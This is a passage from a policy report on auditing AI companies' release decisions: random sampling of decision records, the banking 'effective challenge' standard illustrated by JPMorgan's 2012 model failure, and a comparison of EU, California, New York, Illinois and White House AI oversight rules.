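Reopening rules catch only the decisions that somebody complains about, so an auditor should also pick some at random, including launches that nobody disputed and releases that the company refused. The auditor checks whether the record existed on the day, whether each objection got an answer that addressed it, and whether the company kept its conditions. Ideally, the auditor reads the record before learning how the release turned out, to avoid the hindsight bias that Fischhoff and Beyth found.

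Suppose a company makes 60 such decisions a year and an auditor examines 12. If 12 of the 60 have an unanswered objection, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only three do, the chance is about one half. Sampling is therefore much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test runs, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, and found three incidents. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. To find rare events, a company needs an automated search of everything, with people reading what it flags.

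Anthropic's yearly outside reviews examine procedure but not the substance of decisions. A useful audit should examine both, because a company can answer every objection on time without addressing any of them.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost billions. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", a test of whether criticism has substance. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These people need the right incentives and enough competence and influence.

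Effective challenge is stricter than asking for comments because it requires influence. A reviewer whom managers always ignore has not provided it, however skilled the reviewer is. In April 2026 the American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, more flexible version that keeps the idea but does not cover generative AI. British banks have worked under similar principles from their own regulator since May 2024.

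In the best-known failure, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model in January 2012 for measuring the risk of a portfolio that traders ran from London, and the reported risk fell by about half. The reviewers let the model into use with known problems still on a list of things to fix. The bank's own inquiry later found that they had not been rigorous enough and may have been under pressure to finish. The model depended on figures that staff copied by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

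An AI company can apply the test to its own records by counting how many of the last 20 written objections changed a test, a safeguard, a condition or a decision. There is no correct number, because some objections are wrong. If none of the 20 changed anything, the board should find out whether the objectors are consistently mistaken or are being ignored.

### What the law requires

Five sets of rules now make AI developers report on risk or submit to outside checks.

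| Rules | Main reports | Outside checks | Record of internal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model report to the EU's AI Office, with updates | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework, report at each release, incident reports within 15 days | None required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None required | Not required |
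| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | No express requirement known |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | No published requirement |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a decision record. A company that signs it must explain to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Those conditions are much like a list of reopening events. The company must also describe how it reached the decision and whether outside advice played a part. Under the Code, staff being free to challenge risk decisions is a sign of a healthy culture, but the company does not have to record who objected.

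California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. If a company removes sensitive passages from a published document, it has to keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could violate it by claiming its experts were unanimous when they were not, though probably not by saying nothing about their views.

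The Illinois audits could go further. The law firm Morrison Foerster described them in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first that any state has required of large developers. The Accord may have an effect sooner. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to keep each written objection to a release with its answer and to show both to the auditor.
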